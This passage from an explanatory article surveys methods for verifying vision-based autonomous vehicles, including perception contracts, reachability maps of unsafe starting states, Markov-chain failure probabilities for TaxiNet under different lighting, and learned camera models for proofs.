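If engineers know how large the perception error is in each place, they can also plan the route and design the controller to account for it. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained vision network to compress each camera image into a few numbers, then fits a curve that bounds the error of those numbers as a function of the vehicle's state. An optimiser chooses a path and a feedback controller together so that the vehicle satisfies its constraints for any error within the bounds. It also tends to choose paths through places where the perception error is small.

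The guarantee rests on four assumptions: disturbances and sensor noise are bounded, the model of the dynamics is smooth, the error from linearizing that model has a known bound, and the perception error stays within the fitted curve. Leeman and colleagues tested the last assumption on 500 random states. The curve covered the error in 91.4% of the states with 50 calibration images and in 99% with 500. They say that the curve is most reliable near the calibration data and that a new environment requires recalibration.

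They ran each simulated system 750 times, from 15 starting states. A car in a partly hidden car park reached its goal without a collision in 98.53% of runs and violated a constraint in 1.6%. With a controller that trusted its estimates, the car violated a constraint in 6.53% of runs. If every assumption had held exactly, there would have been no violations, so the 1.6% measures how far the guarantee fell short in practice. A simulated quadrotor had no violations, even with the controller that trusted its estimates. A real wheeled robot completed three runs in an office without a collision. Three clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, so they show that the method works on hardware but provide almost no information about how often it fails. None of these tests varied the weather.

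### Questions that falsification cannot answer

Falsification can prove that a simulated system fails under some condition. Other methods answer different questions, and each needs its own assumptions:

| Method | Question | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Perception contract | How wrong may the estimates be, and in which conditions are they good enough? | The vehicle model is right and the sampled outputs are representative |
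| Reachability with the real network | From which starting states does the system fail in this weather? | The simulator is accurate and the grid is fine enough |
| Reachability with bounded error | Which starting states are safe whatever the error, up to a limit? | Real errors stay below the limit |
| Probabilistic model | How likely is a failure within a given time? | The test images are representative and errors do not persist |
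| Learned camera model | Is every state in this range safe in all the modelled conditions? | The generated images match real ones |

#### Mapping the unsafe starting states

Reachability analysis works backwards from failure. For the taxiing aircraft, Chakraborty and Bansal defined failure as 10 metres or more from the centreline. They wanted to find what they call the backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the aircraft ends up there. They laid a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 points over the sideways position, the position along the runway and the heading, rendered one image at each point, and recorded the resulting steering command.

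They could then compute a score for every point without simulating a run from each. In a simplified form with discrete steps, the rule is

score of a state = the smaller of (its distance from failure) and (the score of the next state)

This is the robustness score for the requirement "always less than 10 metres from the centreline". Neighbouring runs pass through many of the same states, so the calculation reuses their scores and renders nothing twice. The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 67.5 days to simulate a run from every grid point.

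The result is a map of the unsafe starts, which makes different conditions easy to compare. Near the misleading runway marking, the unsafe region was smaller at 9 pm than in the morning because the network could not detect the marking in the dark. Further along the runway, the unsafe region was larger at night because the network could not detect the centreline either. Chakraborty and Bansal also computed the map for perfect perception. Starts that are unsafe with the network but safe with perfect perception are unsafe only because of the network.

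The map is still an approximation. Its grid points are 22 centimetres apart across the runway and 1.5 metres apart along it, so a failure that occurs only between them could go unnoticed. Each map also takes 6.5 hours and covers a single combination of time and weather, so mapping ten times of day with ten levels of cloud would take about 27 days. The calculation takes longer with more state variables. For an indoor robot with five, it took 6.5 days.

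*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) replaces the images with a state estimate that can be wrong by any amount up to a fixed limit. At every moment, the calculation uses the error that brings the vehicle closest to failure. A state found safe this way is safe for every network whose error stays within the limit, in any weather. Engineers can always choose a limit large enough to include every real error, but the method may then class many safe starting states as unsafe.

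#### Estimating the probability of failure

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates how likely an aircraft guided by TaxiNet is to leave the taxiway within a given number of steps. It replaces the network and its camera with a table of probabilities estimated from 11,108 labelled images. For example, when the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network reported this correctly in 67.5% of images, a turn to one side in 30.4% and a turn to the other in 2.1%. Combining the table with a simple model of the controller and the aircraft gives a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and chance. Standard software then calculates the probability of leaving the taxiway from this chain.

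This took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps. But the probabilities in the table are estimates, and a confidence interval for the final answer could be calculated within two hours only for up to four steps.

The model also draws a new error at every step, independently of the last one, whereas real errors tend to persist, as in the study with the cow. The same assumption affects a safeguard in the model that rejects a suspicious image and takes another. About 18% of images fail the check, so three failures in a row would have a probability of 0.6% if they were independent. The true probability is probably higher, because a second picture of the same glare would probably fail too.

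*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* shows how much the answer depends on the choice of images. It splits the TaxiNet data by light. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. These are the highest probabilities of failure over two stretches of 20 steps, for an aircraft that starts centred and straight at least 90% of the time:

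| Light in the two stretches | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed at random at every step | 30.7% |

The mixed figure of 30.7% is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. The paper also gives a bound for cases where the order of the conditions is not known in advance. If the probability of failure in any one stretch is at most ε, and each stretch leaves the aircraft in a state where that bound still holds, the probability of failure over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 5%, the bound for ten stretches is about 40%.

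Another remedy is to check whether the model fits the new environment where the system will operate. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) combines this check with the safety calculation, using a Markov model whose probabilities are ranges instead of single values.

#### Covering a whole range of light

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) try to prove safety for every image that a camera model can produce. They train a small network to generate the camera image from the vehicle's state and a few physical quantities such as lighting. Verification software can then calculate bounds on the controller's output for a range of states and lighting conditions at once, whereas a simulator would have to render each combination separately.

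On an emergency braking problem with greyscale images and an existing camera model, they either proved each small block of starting states safe or found a failure in it. The best earlier method had left 38% of the range of starting states unresolved. With colour images and their own camera model, they resolved more than 80% of the range. The proofs hold for a real car only as far as the generated images match what its camera would record, so the question of conformance applies to the camera model too.

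The procedure begins with falsification. Random sampling quickly finds most of the failing runs, and the much slower proof methods then run only on the blocks of states where it found no failure.
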